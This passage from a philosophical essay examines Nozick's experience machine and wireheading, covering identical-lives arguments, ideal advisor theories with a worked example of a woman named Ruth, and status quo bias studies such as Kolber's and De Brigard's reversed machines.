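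He also argued that we care about the shape of a life as well as its total happiness. Most of us would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, even if the second contained slightly more happiness overall. This counts against judging a life only by its total pleasure, but it's no reason to stay out of the machine, which could easily supply a life that keeps improving.

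### Whether reality matters only because we want it

A simple argument against the experience machine is that it is bad for us because it doesn't give us the contact with reality that we want. Nozick rejected this argument in 1989 because it makes getting what you want the standard of a good life. He held that connection to reality is "important whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important.

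Desire-based theories and Nozick's view disagree about people who would like to plug in. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if a good life is one in which you get what you want, such people would be better off in the machine. Bramble's 2016 article *The Experience Machine* similarly questions the common assumption that the machine is a problem for hedonists but not for desire-based theories. On Nozick's view, people who want the machine would be missing something good inside it, even if they never wanted that good.

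Suppose an agent learned where its love of reality came from, as Silverstein recommends, and the love faded. If reality was good for the agent only because the agent wanted it, the agent has lost nothing and may as well plug in. But if Nozick is right, the agent no longer wants something that is still valuable, and its reflection has gone wrong.

People who merely want contact with reality would refuse the machine, and so would people who want that contact because they recognize its value. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which explanation is right without some further argument.

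### From refusal to value

Two of the cruder arguments from the experience machine fail. The first is that most reasonable people prefer reality, so reality is valuable. The encyclopedia objects that this infers what people ought to value from what they do value. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't is not making a mistake. The second is that if hedonism were true, most reasonable people would plug in, and since they wouldn't, hedonism is false. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson 2018) credits the philosophers Alex Barber and Fred Feldman with the objection that even if hedonism were true, people who thought it false would still refuse.

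A better version treats the refusals as evidence and asks what best explains them. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set it out in a talk, drawing on a 2013 paper by Weijers and Vanessa Schouten. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. Judged only by how it feels, life in the machine would be much better than life outside.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people still say they prefer reality.
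3. The best explanation of this is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. Hedonism says that only pleasure is good for people in itself, so it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

Steps 3 and 4 each infer a cause, and either inference could fail. Step 3 fails if people refuse the machine because they fear it or are attached to the life they have. Step 4 can fail even if step 3 is right. Silverstein agrees that people care about reality for its own sake, but he thinks pleasure formed this desire, like all our others, so he sees no need to suppose that reality is good for them in itself.

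Stevenson doubts step 3. He suggests that our reactions to the machine are calculations about what we would gain and give up, and don't directly reveal what we think is valuable. This would help explain why people disagree so much about different versions, since two people who value the same things could still make different trade-offs. But anyone who thought that only their own pleasure mattered, and who believed what Nozick says about the machine, would have nothing to weigh against plugging in. So if Stevenson is right, it is harder to learn from a refusal how much someone values reality, but the refusal is still some evidence that they value it.

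Weijers and Nicholls call "the vast majority of reasonable people" an arbitrary but useful standard. They accept that people can care about the wrong things, but reply that ethics has to rely on intuitions about value at some stage. That reply is fair, but reasonable people answering a survey lack the full information and unlimited time of an ideal advisor. The argument would be much stronger if people kept their preference for reality after hearing the best explanations of how they came to have it.

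### Two lives that feel the same

Some philosophers use the experience machine to argue against hedonism without asking whether people would choose to plug in. Crisp compares two lives. In the first, which is pleasant, rich and freely chosen, a person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is courageous, witty and loving. The second life feels exactly the same, but the person spends it in an experience machine. Hedonists have to say that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, and most of us find this hard to believe.

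Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, turned the comparison into a short argument. A and B have lives that feel identical, but B's takes place in a machine. Lin argues that A is better off than B, that hedonism implies A is not better off, and that hedonism is therefore false. Nobody cares about B or depends on him, so concern for a neglected family can't be influencing our judgment. Lin points out that a preference for the status quo can't be distorting it either, because neither person switches lives, and that his premises include no claim about what anyone would choose or desire.

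Hedonists may complain that the second sentence of Lin's argument assumes that they are wrong. Lin replies that the premises of a valid argument can never all be true unless its conclusion is true, and that this doesn't make every valid argument circular. Someone can also have the intuition about A and B without ever having heard of hedonism.

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan had already used a similar case in the 1990s. In Weijers and Nicholls's version, two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, thriving companies and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was having an affair, his children and neighbors were using him, and his partner was stealing from the company, which would soon be bankrupt. Nozick had described a life much like the deceived man's in 1989 and asked whether we would wish it on our children. He observed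 that such a man enjoys his wife's love because he thinks it is real, and doesn't merely enjoy thinking so.

Kagan's example is more vivid than Lin's, but our reaction to it is harder to interpret. The people around the deceived businessman treat him with contempt, and some of our reaction may be anger at them, whereas nobody betrays a person in an experience machine. Kagan's example is realistic, though, and it is easier to trust our judgment about adultery than about life in such a machine.

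De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that we confuse a life's moral contribution with its benefit to the person living it. This reply has some force against Crisp's version, because a great novel and a scientific discovery benefit other people. To test this, suppose that the novel burns before anyone reads it and its author dies without sharing the discoveries. The real life probably still looks better to most readers, though perhaps by less than before.

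### The freebie objection

In a more general objection, Weijers and Nicholls score both of Lin's lives at 7 out of 10 for experience, but give A's life 9 for reality and B's life 1. A's life therefore offers more reality with no loss in experience. No reasonable person is completely certain of any theory of value, so even someone who is 99% confident in hedonism should choose A's life.

Weijers and Nicholls show how little this proves by applying the same kind of comparison to a rival theory, on which a life goes well only insofar as the person's desires are satisfied. Suppose a supporter of this theory must choose between two lives with exactly equal satisfaction, one very happy and the other very unhappy. Even a staunch supporter should take the happy life in case the theory is wrong, and Weijers and Nicholls say that refusing it would seem "arrogant, irrational, or both". Hardly anyone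 would conclude from this choice that the theory was false. They argue that we likewise should not conclude that hedonism is false when people prefer a real life that gives them no less pleasure.

This is a strong objection to any argument based on what people choose. It is weaker against Lin's, which is about which life is better. Someone who is nearly certain that a lottery ticket is worthless should accept it as a gift, but if asked whether it's a winner, they should say almost certainly not. Similarly, a hedonist who is hedging should pick A's life and add that it is probably no better than B's. Weijers and Nicholls treat choosing a life, preferring it and intuitively ranking it higher as effectively equivalent in most cases. They may be right that people mix these up, especially in a survey like Rowland's, which didn't let them say that the lives were equal. But many people who read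 about the deceived businessman think his life was worse than the other man's, not just that it might have been, and hedging doesn't explain that.

So the identical-lives argument still supports something close to Lin's modest conclusion, that we have some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one. But it doesn't establish how much reality is worth. That is a serious limitation here, because wireheading is meant to increase pleasure, not keep it the same. An agent could be sure that A's life was better than B's and still give up reality for a modest increase in happiness.

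A test of how much people value reality has to make them give something up for it, as Nozick's original case did. How much they must give up depends on how unsure they are about hedonism. If a hedonist is 95% confident, choosing the real life is only hedging until the machine's extra pleasure exceeds a twentieth of what reality would be worth if hedonism were false. Weijers and Nicholls propose asking people to rate two strangers' lives from 1 to 10 for how good each was for the person living it. One stranger was very happy and spent a whole life in a perfect machine, while the other was slightly happy and lived in reality. Weijers and Nicholls would consider it reasonable to reject hedonism unless the vast majority rated the machine life higher. This seems harsh, since a 60–40 split in favor of the machine would count against hedonism. Still, hedonists would have to explain why 40% of people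 got the answer wrong when, on their view, pleasure was the only thing to compare.

### Many values

Nozick's arguments mostly concern a single person's life. Writers on AI have claimed more broadly that human beings value many different things for their own sake and would still do so after reflection.

Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) begins with the futurist Greg Stock's prediction that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery with something much more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible but said he would make sure never to take them, and the two men surprised each other.

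He grants that happiness is involved in most of what we do. If he takes ibuprofen while writing, his headache goes away, but his main reason for taking it may be to finish what he is writing. All our values reduce to happiness only if it is the *only* result we care about, and he thinks that is very hard to show. Stephen Law gives a similar example in the John Templeton Foundation's *The Experience Machine Beckons. How Should We Respond?* (2026). A woman gives to charity and feels good afterwards, but it doesn't follow that she gave in order to feel good.

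Yudkowsky also admits that he wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a locked room where nobody would ever see them. This sounds like a concession to Sidgwick, who saw no value in things that no mind encounters. Yudkowsky answers that a scientific discovery has its full value only when the discovery is real and someone enjoys it. This is close to Moore's view that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. If Yudkowsky is right, a hedonist can't infer "only experience is good" from "nothing is good without experience".

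He applies the same standard to the future of humanity. He would be disturbed if people fell in love with mindless simulations, even if they never found out, and he cares whether people reach their happiness by their own efforts or because someone is manipulating them. Arbital's *Complexity of value* explains why such values are hard to protect indirectly. Free people are often happier, but a powerful agent devoted to happiness would protect freedom only until it found a more effective way to produce happiness. The best outcome by its standard is a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

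In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles you give it, exactly as stated and forever. If you give it hedonistic utilitarianism, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each enjoying the same moment in an endless loop. If you define pleasure by what happens in human brains, it might rewire us to feel ecstatic while we lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value.

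### Which values reflection would keep

These arguments make a good case that people now value things besides pleasure. Muehlhauser argued in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) that neuroscience confirms this. But hedonists like Silverstein can agree, because they think reflection would change these values or show that they are mistaken.

Toby, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, made this objection. He thinks that only happiness makes a person's life go well, but that people also aim at other things. On this view, you can be certain that you would fight to avoid the pill and still believe that your life would go better if someone slipped it into your drink. Toby says Yudkowsky asked whether we *should* care about anything besides happiness, but answered by describing what he *does* care about. This seems right. Yudkowsky's promise never to take the pill protects his present values,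 and an agent with bad values could make the same promise.

Muehlhauser and Helm have a similar problem, partly because of evidence they cite. To show that people don't know their own values, they describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and most of the men didn't notice and explained why they had chosen it, though they hadn't. If we understand our preferences that badly, our instant dislike of a universe full of tiny blissful minds is weak evidence of what we would want on reflection. Muehlhauser and Helm also recommend that an AI follow the values we would have if we knew more and had more of the desires we want to have. They list as an advantage that this process may simplify our values, and ask whether they would still demand ice cream if they could choose their own preferences.

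Reflection could simplify an agent's values without making them hedonistic. Someone who decides to stop wanting ice cream is giving up a pleasure. Another person might stop caring about status and revenge but still value friendship and knowledge. To show that simplification leads to wireheading, a hedonist has to explain why agents would give up every value except pleasure, and the arguments in the previous section don't establish that.

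Another defense of present values is that nobody can be wrong about them. In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala argues that if you refuse wireheading, try it and then want it, the procedure has changed you rather than revealed a mistake. He imagines "anti-wireheading", which puts people in excruciating pain and makes them desperate to stay in it. Nobody would say that those people had been wrong to refuse it beforehand.

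The example shows that wanting something afterwards doesn't justify it, but Sotala's general claim is too strong. Railton's Lonnie was wrong to want milk, because it wouldn't make him feel better. In the comments below the post, Wei Dai says he has this kind of correction in mind. An AI might tell you that you would want to be a wirehead if you knew what it felt like, just as it might tell someone who picked red ice cream for its color that they would prefer the taste of the blue. Sotala accepts that he would switch to the blue, because he wanted the best-tasting ice cream all along. He wouldn't switch if he had wanted the best ice cream *that wasn't blue*, and he thinks people who refuse wireheading are in that position because they want the best life they can have without it.

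Another commenter compares this with someone who refuses sushi, tries it and loves it. That person wrongly expected to dislike sushi, while someone who refuses wireheading already expects to enjoy it immensely. Nozick's readers also expect this, since he tells them that the machine works and that their lives in it can be blissful. Wei Dai is right that they still have something to learn, because knowing that something will feel wonderful is different from knowing how wonderful. Sotala doubts that learning this would change many minds. A memory of bliss isn't itself blissful, and he expects that simply adding the knowledge to someone's mind would leave their preferences as they were. If the memory came with a craving strong enough to overwhelm every other desire, adding it would seem closer to wireheading the person than to informing them.

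## The case that reflection gives no single answer

Wei Dai thought that knowing what bliss feels like might change the minds of people who refuse wireheading, and Sotala doubted it. To settle this, we would need a right way to give someone that knowledge. But there may be several reasonable ways that lead to opposite conclusions about wireheading.

People who start with different values may end with different ones. For example, someone who cares only about how they feel and someone who would suffer for the truth could both learn everything there is to know and still disagree about wireheading. More awkwardly, one person with one set of starting values might endorse wireheading after reflecting in one way and reject it after reflecting in another. The question of what that person would want on reflection would then have no answer until someone specified how they were to reflect.

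### How ideal advisor theories work

An ideal advisor theory defines what is good for you as what a better-informed version of you would want. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces the approach to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, moral considerations aside, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, that one does more for their well-being. The test requires a judge who knows both options, but it doesn't mention pleasure or any other particular good.

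Brandt's test, which asks what you would desire with full information, goes wrong even in trivial cases. In a LessWrong post, Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 point out that someone who wants to see a film should look up the starting time, but their fully informed self would already know it and have no desire to look. Railton's version avoids this problem because the idealized self only advises the actual person. According to Sobel, the philosopher David Lewis requires a judge to have perfectly accurate powers of imagination, but not to know every fact. That requirement may be no easier to meet for wireheading, since it is unclear whether anyone could imagine such bliss perfectly without feeling it.

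Shemmer objects that Railton's version doesn't give the advisor the standard he needs for deciding what to want for the actual person. An advisor who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might enjoy the thought of his actual self suffering. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because a benevolent person wants what is good for someone else, and "good for someone" is the phrase being defined.

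### Why idealize at all?

On these theories, your informed wishes make things good for you rather than detecting a goodness that was already there. The philosopher David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why, in that case, anyone should bother to improve the wishes. We replace the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, Enoch writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading" (quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate by the pseudonymous writer Gwern).

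Enoch considers several other reasons for idealizing. One is that idealized wishes give more believable results than actual ones, but he thinks a theory needs more support than that, because we could devise many theories that give believable results. Another, from Lewis, is that we ordinarily try to picture something more fully when we are unsure whether it would be good for us. Enoch replies that we do this because we believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value and that a clearer picture helps us find them. He concedes that his argument doesn't count against theories offered as revisions of ordinary thinking. As Sobel notes, the best-known defenders of idealizing, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, usually offered their theories this way.

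Sobel's own answer is simpler. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we would have them clear their palate between flavors, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps give the taster an accurate idea of what each flavor is like, and we can see why they help without knowing the person's favorite in advance. The same goes for a whole life. Sobel argues that if you want something only because you have a false idea of it, then in a sense you don't want the thing itself. The idealization therefore has to be accurate about what the option would be like, not about whether it is good.

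Enoch was not persuaded, and he replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's answer seems to explain why an advisor should be well informed. It also explains why the advisor's wishes can matter to the actual person. Enoch thinks that only actual wishes guarantee a connection between people and their good, but hardly anyone feels alienated from a restaurant because they needed a local to recommend it. Similarly, a parent who says "try it, you might like it" gives the child a good reason to try it.

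Someone selling a pleasure machine could use the same words. We assume that tasting ice cream doesn't change the taster's standards, and Sobel's defense of idealizing relies on a similar assumption. He says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee an accurate forecast. Fifteen years earlier, he had argued that no advisor could accurately forecast every available life.

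### What an advisor would have to live through

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach "unworkable". As Muehlhauser and crazy88 reconstruct it, his main argument depends on the claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave you unable to experience another as its owner would. If the first claim is right, an advisor has to live such a life, along with all the others, because reading about it isn't enough to judge it.

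In the serial version, the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers each. These memories cause a problem, which Sobel illustrates with a first kiss. An advisor who remembers many kisses from earlier lives can no longer find out what the next one would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, adds that the news of John F. Kennedy's assassination could shock the advisor only once, however many lives included 1963.

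Wireheading makes this much worse. Suppose the advisor spends fifty years in constant bliss and then lives an ordinary life. Breakfast with an old friend may then feel mostly like the absence of that bliss, so the advisor learns very little about what the breakfast is like for someone who has never used the machine. If the ordinary life comes first, memories of it probably won't spoil the bliss, but the advisor will have to give a verdict right after leaving the machine. And if the choices include entering the machine at fifty and entering it at sixty, the advisor will already remember the bliss when living whichever of those lives comes second.

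The amnesia version is meant to fix this. The advisor forgets everything, including being an advisor, and experiences the first life as the person living it. The advisor then forgets that life before starting the next, so that a first kiss in each life feels like a first. After the last life, the advisor remembers all of them at once and compares them. Campbell likens this to waking from a series of vivid dreams.

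Sobel thinks the problems begin when the memories return. Suddenly remembering a life, alongside hundreds of others, is very different from living it. The advisor now has an outlook that none of those lives contained, and may be unable to judge from it how good each life was. The process might also drive the advisor insane. We could stipulate that it doesn't, but perhaps anyone enough like you to be an authority on your good would go insane. Or the advisor, having known near-perfect lives, might decide that you would be better off dead, much as we might despair of our own life after severe brain damage. An advisor who remembered the machine's bliss could react this way to every ordinary life, and recommend the machine partly out of contempt for ordinary lives.

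A further difficulty arises when one of the lives is a wirehead's, because years of stimulation might leave a craving as well as a memory. If amnesia removes only the memory, the craving will distort the agent's experience of every later life. If it removes both, we have to decide what to restore at the end. The memory alone may carry as little force as the memory of an old toothache, but if we restore the craving too, we are asking a wirehead for the verdict. It is hard to see what would make either of these the accurate memory.

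The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains it by contrasting two choices. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change your tastes, but choosing a life of close attention to other people over a life of resolute obtuseness develops some sensibilities and stifles others. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to be so "chameleon-like" that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. The same problem seems to arise in comparing the life of a wirehead with that of a person who loves reality.

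Rosati also doubted that people would care what such an advisor wanted. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like them to. Similarly, a person appalled by wireheading could be even more appalled to hear that their advisor came out of the machine begging to go back.

Norlin observes that Rosati doesn't prove that an ideal advisor is impossible, and that her arguments apply only if the advisor has to know everything about the options. They might not apply to an advisor who knew only as much as the actual person could take in. Gwern makes a similar point about Sobel, whose argument seems to require an advisor who never errs. If we allow some mistakes, an imperfect memory of a first kiss is not a serious problem. This reply is sensible for most choices. A small error in the advisor's picture of two careers,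 for example, would lead to at most a small error in the advice. But for wireheading, the error could be large enough to reverse the advice.

### One person, two advisors

Ruth is a hypothetical fifty-year-old who translates novels, has a few close friends, and is moderately happy. Someone offers to connect her to a machine that would give her pure pleasure for the rest of her life. Nobody depends on her, and the machine never fails. She wants to know whether an informed version of herself would want her to accept.

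Under one procedure, Ruth's advisor spends a year in the machine and remembers it afterward. Under the other, her advisor never enters the machine but reads a completely accurate report about it. From the report, the advisor learns how intense the bliss is, that it never fades, what it does to the brain, and that Ruth would want to go back if she tried the machine.

We can illustrate this with made-up numbers. Let *P* be how pleasant a life is, from 0 to 100, and *C* how much it contains of the other things Ruth cares about, such as friendship and good work. Her advisor scores each life as *wP* + (1 − *w*)*C*, where *w* is the weight given to pleasure. Life in the machine has *P* = 100 and *C* = 0, so it scores 100*w*. Her present life has *P* = 30 and *C* = 70, so it scores 70 − 40*w*. Life in the machine scores higher whenever *w* is above one half.

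| Advisor | Weight on pleasure (*w*) | Machine | Present life | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | 0.3 | 30 | 58 | Refuse |
| Samples the bliss | 0.8 | 80 | 38 | Accept |

The advisors agree about *P* and *C*. That is realistic if Campbell is right that idealized agents who experienced the same lives would rank them the same way by how good they feel, as people who enjoyed two flavors in exactly the same way would agree on which tasted better. The advisor who only reads has to take this ranking from the report. But Campbell adds that agreeing on which life feels best doesn't mean agreeing on which to want. The most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and Campbell hopes that most of us, once idealized, would not want that life for ourselves. Ruth's advisors disagree only about *w*, and no description of the machine contains the correct value of *w*.

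The advisor who tried the machine can object that the other has no idea what a *P* of 100 is like. Reading that an experience is overwhelmingly wonderful is a poor substitute for having it, and Railton asked for an advisor who was "vividly" informed. The objection has force. If Ruth had never been in love, we wouldn't put much trust in her advisor's conclusion that love was overrated if it came only from reading a good report.

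The advisor who read the report can answer that, besides providing information, a year of stimulation trained a brain to want something, and would have done so whether or not it was worth wanting. If the machine had delivered its current whenever Ruth looked at a brick, her advisor might have come back praising bricks. Joe Carlsmith, who discusses a version of this case that he credits to Carl Shulman, considers the rule that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. He notes that the rule also casts doubt on many things we don't want to give up. For example, people grow attached to their home town, but would have grown attached to a different one if they had been born there. In Shulman's version, the machine uses strong reward signals of the kind people get from travel, good food and romance, so we can't simply dismiss its effect as foreign to the way people normally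 form values.

Sobel's defense of idealizing doesn't decide between the advisors either, because it calls for an accurate understanding of both options. The reader may lack an accurate sense of the bliss, and the sampler may have lost any accurate sense of an evening with friends as Ruth now enjoys it. An advisor who had both accurate senses at once would be Rosati's chameleon.

Shemmer offers the reader some help. He imagines an advisor who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who then wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for that person to convert, and proposes that an advisor should give only advice that could be justified to someone the person has good reason to trust. "You would understand if you had felt it" doesn't seem to meet this standard. But Ruth might have a trusted friend who has spent a year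 in the machine and agrees with the sampler. She would then have to decide whether that year was a reason to trust the friend more or less.

As a compromise, we could let the advisor recover from wireheading until the craving wears off, but we would have to say how long to wait. If the advisor's enthusiasm fades after five years, perhaps the craving had distorted their judgment, or perhaps they have forgotten what the bliss was like.

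Another compromise is to consult many advisors. Sobel objected in 1994 that there would be too many voices, since Ruth at twenty and Ruth at fifty might have idealized selves who disagree. In response, Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which versions of Ruth who developed along different paths vote and trade. They admit that someone has to choose the members carefully, because if most paths lead to madness, a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad". Similarly, a parliament of a hundred would probably vote for the bliss machine if seventy members had spent a year in it, but probably not if only thirty had. The members might strike a deal, perhaps ordinary life until Ruth is eighty and the machine after that, but its terms would depend on how many seats each side had.

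Ruth also can't settle the question by asking which choice she would be glad of afterwards, because she may be glad of her choice whether she enters the machine or refuses. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, describes the general problem. If you use your preferences to break a tie between two lives, you still have to decide which preference to use.

### Deciding which reflection to trust

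Carlsmith argues that Ruth's difficulty affects the whole idea that our true values are the ones we would have after ideal reflection. He contrasts people with a robot whose program contains the goal of making paperclips. We could make the robot cleverer and better informed without changing that goal, and we could check that it hadn't changed. But we wouldn't need idealization to discover the robot's values, because we could read them in its program. People's values are a tangle of conflicting habits, feelings and principles, which reflection has to make coherent. So we can't require reflection to leave Ruth's "real" values unchanged, because on this view her real values are whatever reflection produces.

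He then looks for something that could pick out the right process. The most natural candidate is full information, but people who learned the same facts in a different order might end up with different values, and a mind that could hold all the facts would be so unlike Ruth's that she might not recognize its concerns as hers. The philosopher J. David Velleman, whom Campbell quotes, had made a related point about Brandt's theory. Nobody can know everything, so we would have to alter a person's psychology to make it possible, and "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick." And if Ruth can't work out from facts alone what to want now, even complete knowledge wouldn't show her how to resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake.

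Ruth might instead use whichever process she already favors. But she may be torn about that too, and her opinion of a process could be mistaken. If she asks which process she would favor after ideal reflection, her reasoning is circular, because she hasn't yet said what ideal reflection is. Requiring the person who comes out of a process to approve of it doesn't help much, because the sampler and the reader each approve of their own process. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

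Carlsmith's last complaint is that this way of thinking makes people too passive. Suppose someone resolves to do whatever they would do with full information, and then gets full information. Their resolution no longer helps, because they are already in that situation and still have to decide what to do. Carlsmith concludes that the various people Ruth could become are only candidate advisors, and that she has to choose how far to trust each of them. She could reject their advice even if they all agreed. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

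This seems right about what Ruth will have to do. Nobody else can decide for her whether a year of bliss would count as education or damage. But if she may choose her advisor and can predict what each will say, she can pick the one who agrees with her, and then it isn't obvious what reflection has added. Carlsmith thinks such choices needn't be arbitrary, though he admits he hasn't worked out why. He still allows for ordinary mistakes. If Ruth accepted the machine because she wrongly believed her friends would be in it with her, every advisor could correct her.

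### How far the disagreement extends

Reflection could still rule some things out. Carlsmith allows that almost none of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so those would be mistakes for him whichever self he listened to. Many questions about wireheading may be just as easy. If Ruth were in untreatable agony, both her advisors might well recommend the machine, and if it offered only slightly more pleasure than her present life, both would probably advise against it. With the weights in the table, even the sampler would turn down a machine whose *P* was below 47.5. The advisors disagree over a range of offers, and some philosophers would say that the two lives are not comparable within that range, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. One commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests this about lives that some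 informed selves recommend and others don't.

That reply is harder to accept here because the range is wide. It runs from a machine about one and a half times as pleasant as Ruth's present life to the best one anybody could build, and it includes most of the offers that people argue about.

Most reasonable procedures might still agree about wireheading, and Ruth's sampler may be an unusual result of a badly designed one. Sotala's expectation that mere knowledge of bliss would change few minds supports this. If we tried a hundred ways of informing Ruth, and only those that ran current through her brain for months led her to accept, we could reasonably attribute her acceptance to the current. But nobody yet knows how perfected bliss would affect people. Ten minutes of it might change most people's minds with no sign of craving afterwards, and the sampler would then look much more like someone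 who had learned something. So the indeterminacy may come partly from our ignorance of psychology, and better evidence could reduce it.

Betting on convergence, however, carries a risk. The argument for the bet is that if good procedures agree, Ruth gains by deferring to them, and if they don't, she loses nothing because no answer was better than another. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that this holds only for someone whose values are still unsettled. Ruth may care a great deal about her friends, and if she defers to a procedure that happens to involve sampling, she could lose something she was right to want to protect.

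Moral realists can reject the idea that a verdict is correct because reflection produced it. They believe that some things are good whatever anyone would want, so they see reflection as an instrument that, like Enoch's watch, can work well or badly. If Ruth's advisors disagree about how much pleasure matters compared with everything else, at least one of them is wrong. Enoch thinks people ordinarily understand reflection this way when they try to imagine an option more fully before choosing it. This view also explains why Ruth is anxious to pick the right advisor. Her worry would be strange if either advisor's verdict would be correct simply because that advisor gave it.

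But realism implies only that there is an answer. To find it, Ruth has to know which advisor is reliable, and realists disagree about that. Sinhababu thinks that attending to a pleasure shows us its goodness, so a year in the machine would provide excellent evidence, at least about how good pleasure is. Nozick thought that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, so an advisor who had stopped caring about it would no longer be a reliable judge of what matters.

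## Does attachment to the present life explain the refusals?

Everyone who considers Nozick's offer is, as far as they know, already living in reality, so accepting it would mean giving up both reality and the only life they have ever had. If people refuse because they value reality, an ideal advisor who shared their values might well refuse too. But if they refuse because they dislike leaving what they know, that reluctance could fade once the advisor knew both lives equally well.

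### Turning the choice around

Adam Kolber proposed a way to separate these motives in *Mental Statism and the Experience Machine* (1994). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, he asked whether you would get off an experience machine you were already connected to, even though you would lose a lot of pleasure. Only the starting point differs from Nozick's case. Anyone who refuses Nozick's machine because reality matters more to them than the extra pleasure should leave Kolber's machine for the same reason.

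Research on other choices suggests that many people would keep the life they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One study it reviews asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their less reliable service, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

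People may refuse partly because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. According to *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013), people value a gain about half as much as avoiding an equivalent loss. By that ratio, a new life would have to offer about twice as much as the old one before the exchange seemed worthwhile.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in either direction would be bad, they owe us an explanation (quoted in EA Forum's *The reversal test*). This is because very few of the values a quantity could take are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them (quoted in LessWrong's *reversal test*). Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give a good explanation. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition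 to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord missed one way to do so, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

The test doesn't seem to fit Nozick's machine, because it relies on changing a quantity in both directions. If the quantity is the share of your life spent in contact with reality, you are presumably already at 100% and can't go higher. It is no great coincidence for the best amount to lie at the end of a scale. Kolber's question avoids this problem because it keeps the same two lives and swaps which of them is the default, much as the electricity study did.

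The swap can show whether a person values keeping the life they already have. Suppose the machine offers them extra pleasure worth *b*, contact with reality is worth *r* to them, and keeping their existing life, whichever it is, is worth *s*. Outside the machine, they refuse to enter if *r* + *s* > *b*. Inside it, they refuse to leave if *b* + *s* > *r*. They can do both only if *s* is greater than the difference between *b* and *r*, which is impossible when *s* is zero.

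But it doesn't follow that *r* is small. If *b* is 10, *r* is 12 and *s* is 3, the person keeps their current life both times, but would choose reality if they had no attachment to either life. If *b* is 12 and *r* is 10, they still keep their current life both times, but would choose the machine without that attachment. So even a perfect demonstration of status quo bias wouldn't show what an unbiased person prefers.

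### De Brigard's reversed machines

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been living in an experience machine, and then to decide whether to unplug. Weijers summarizes three versions of the question in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Each version went to 24 students, and the versions differed in what awaited them outside the machine.

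In one version, the real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87% of the students would have stayed in the machine (Rowland 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*). In another, they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 50% would still have stayed. A neutral version didn't describe the real life, and students found it about as attractive as the life in Monaco. De Brigard then tried a second neutral version, which added that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", and 59% would have stayed.

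The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13% chose reality when De Brigard reversed the thought experiment, but that figure comes only from the prison version, in which three of 24 students did so. Someone who cared a great deal about reality might still stay in a machine to avoid prison, so this is the least informative of the four results.

In De Brigard's Monaco scenario, half the students wouldn't leave for a millionaire's life that is real and also sounds more pleasant. Hedonism and a love of reality both seem to recommend leaving, so this is good evidence that something else influenced them. A hedonist could object that sudden wealth makes people happier only until they get used to it, and that a stranger's life in Monaco might be lonely. Some students may have had this in mind, but the result still makes it harder to use De Brigard's experiments to show that people care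 only about pleasure.

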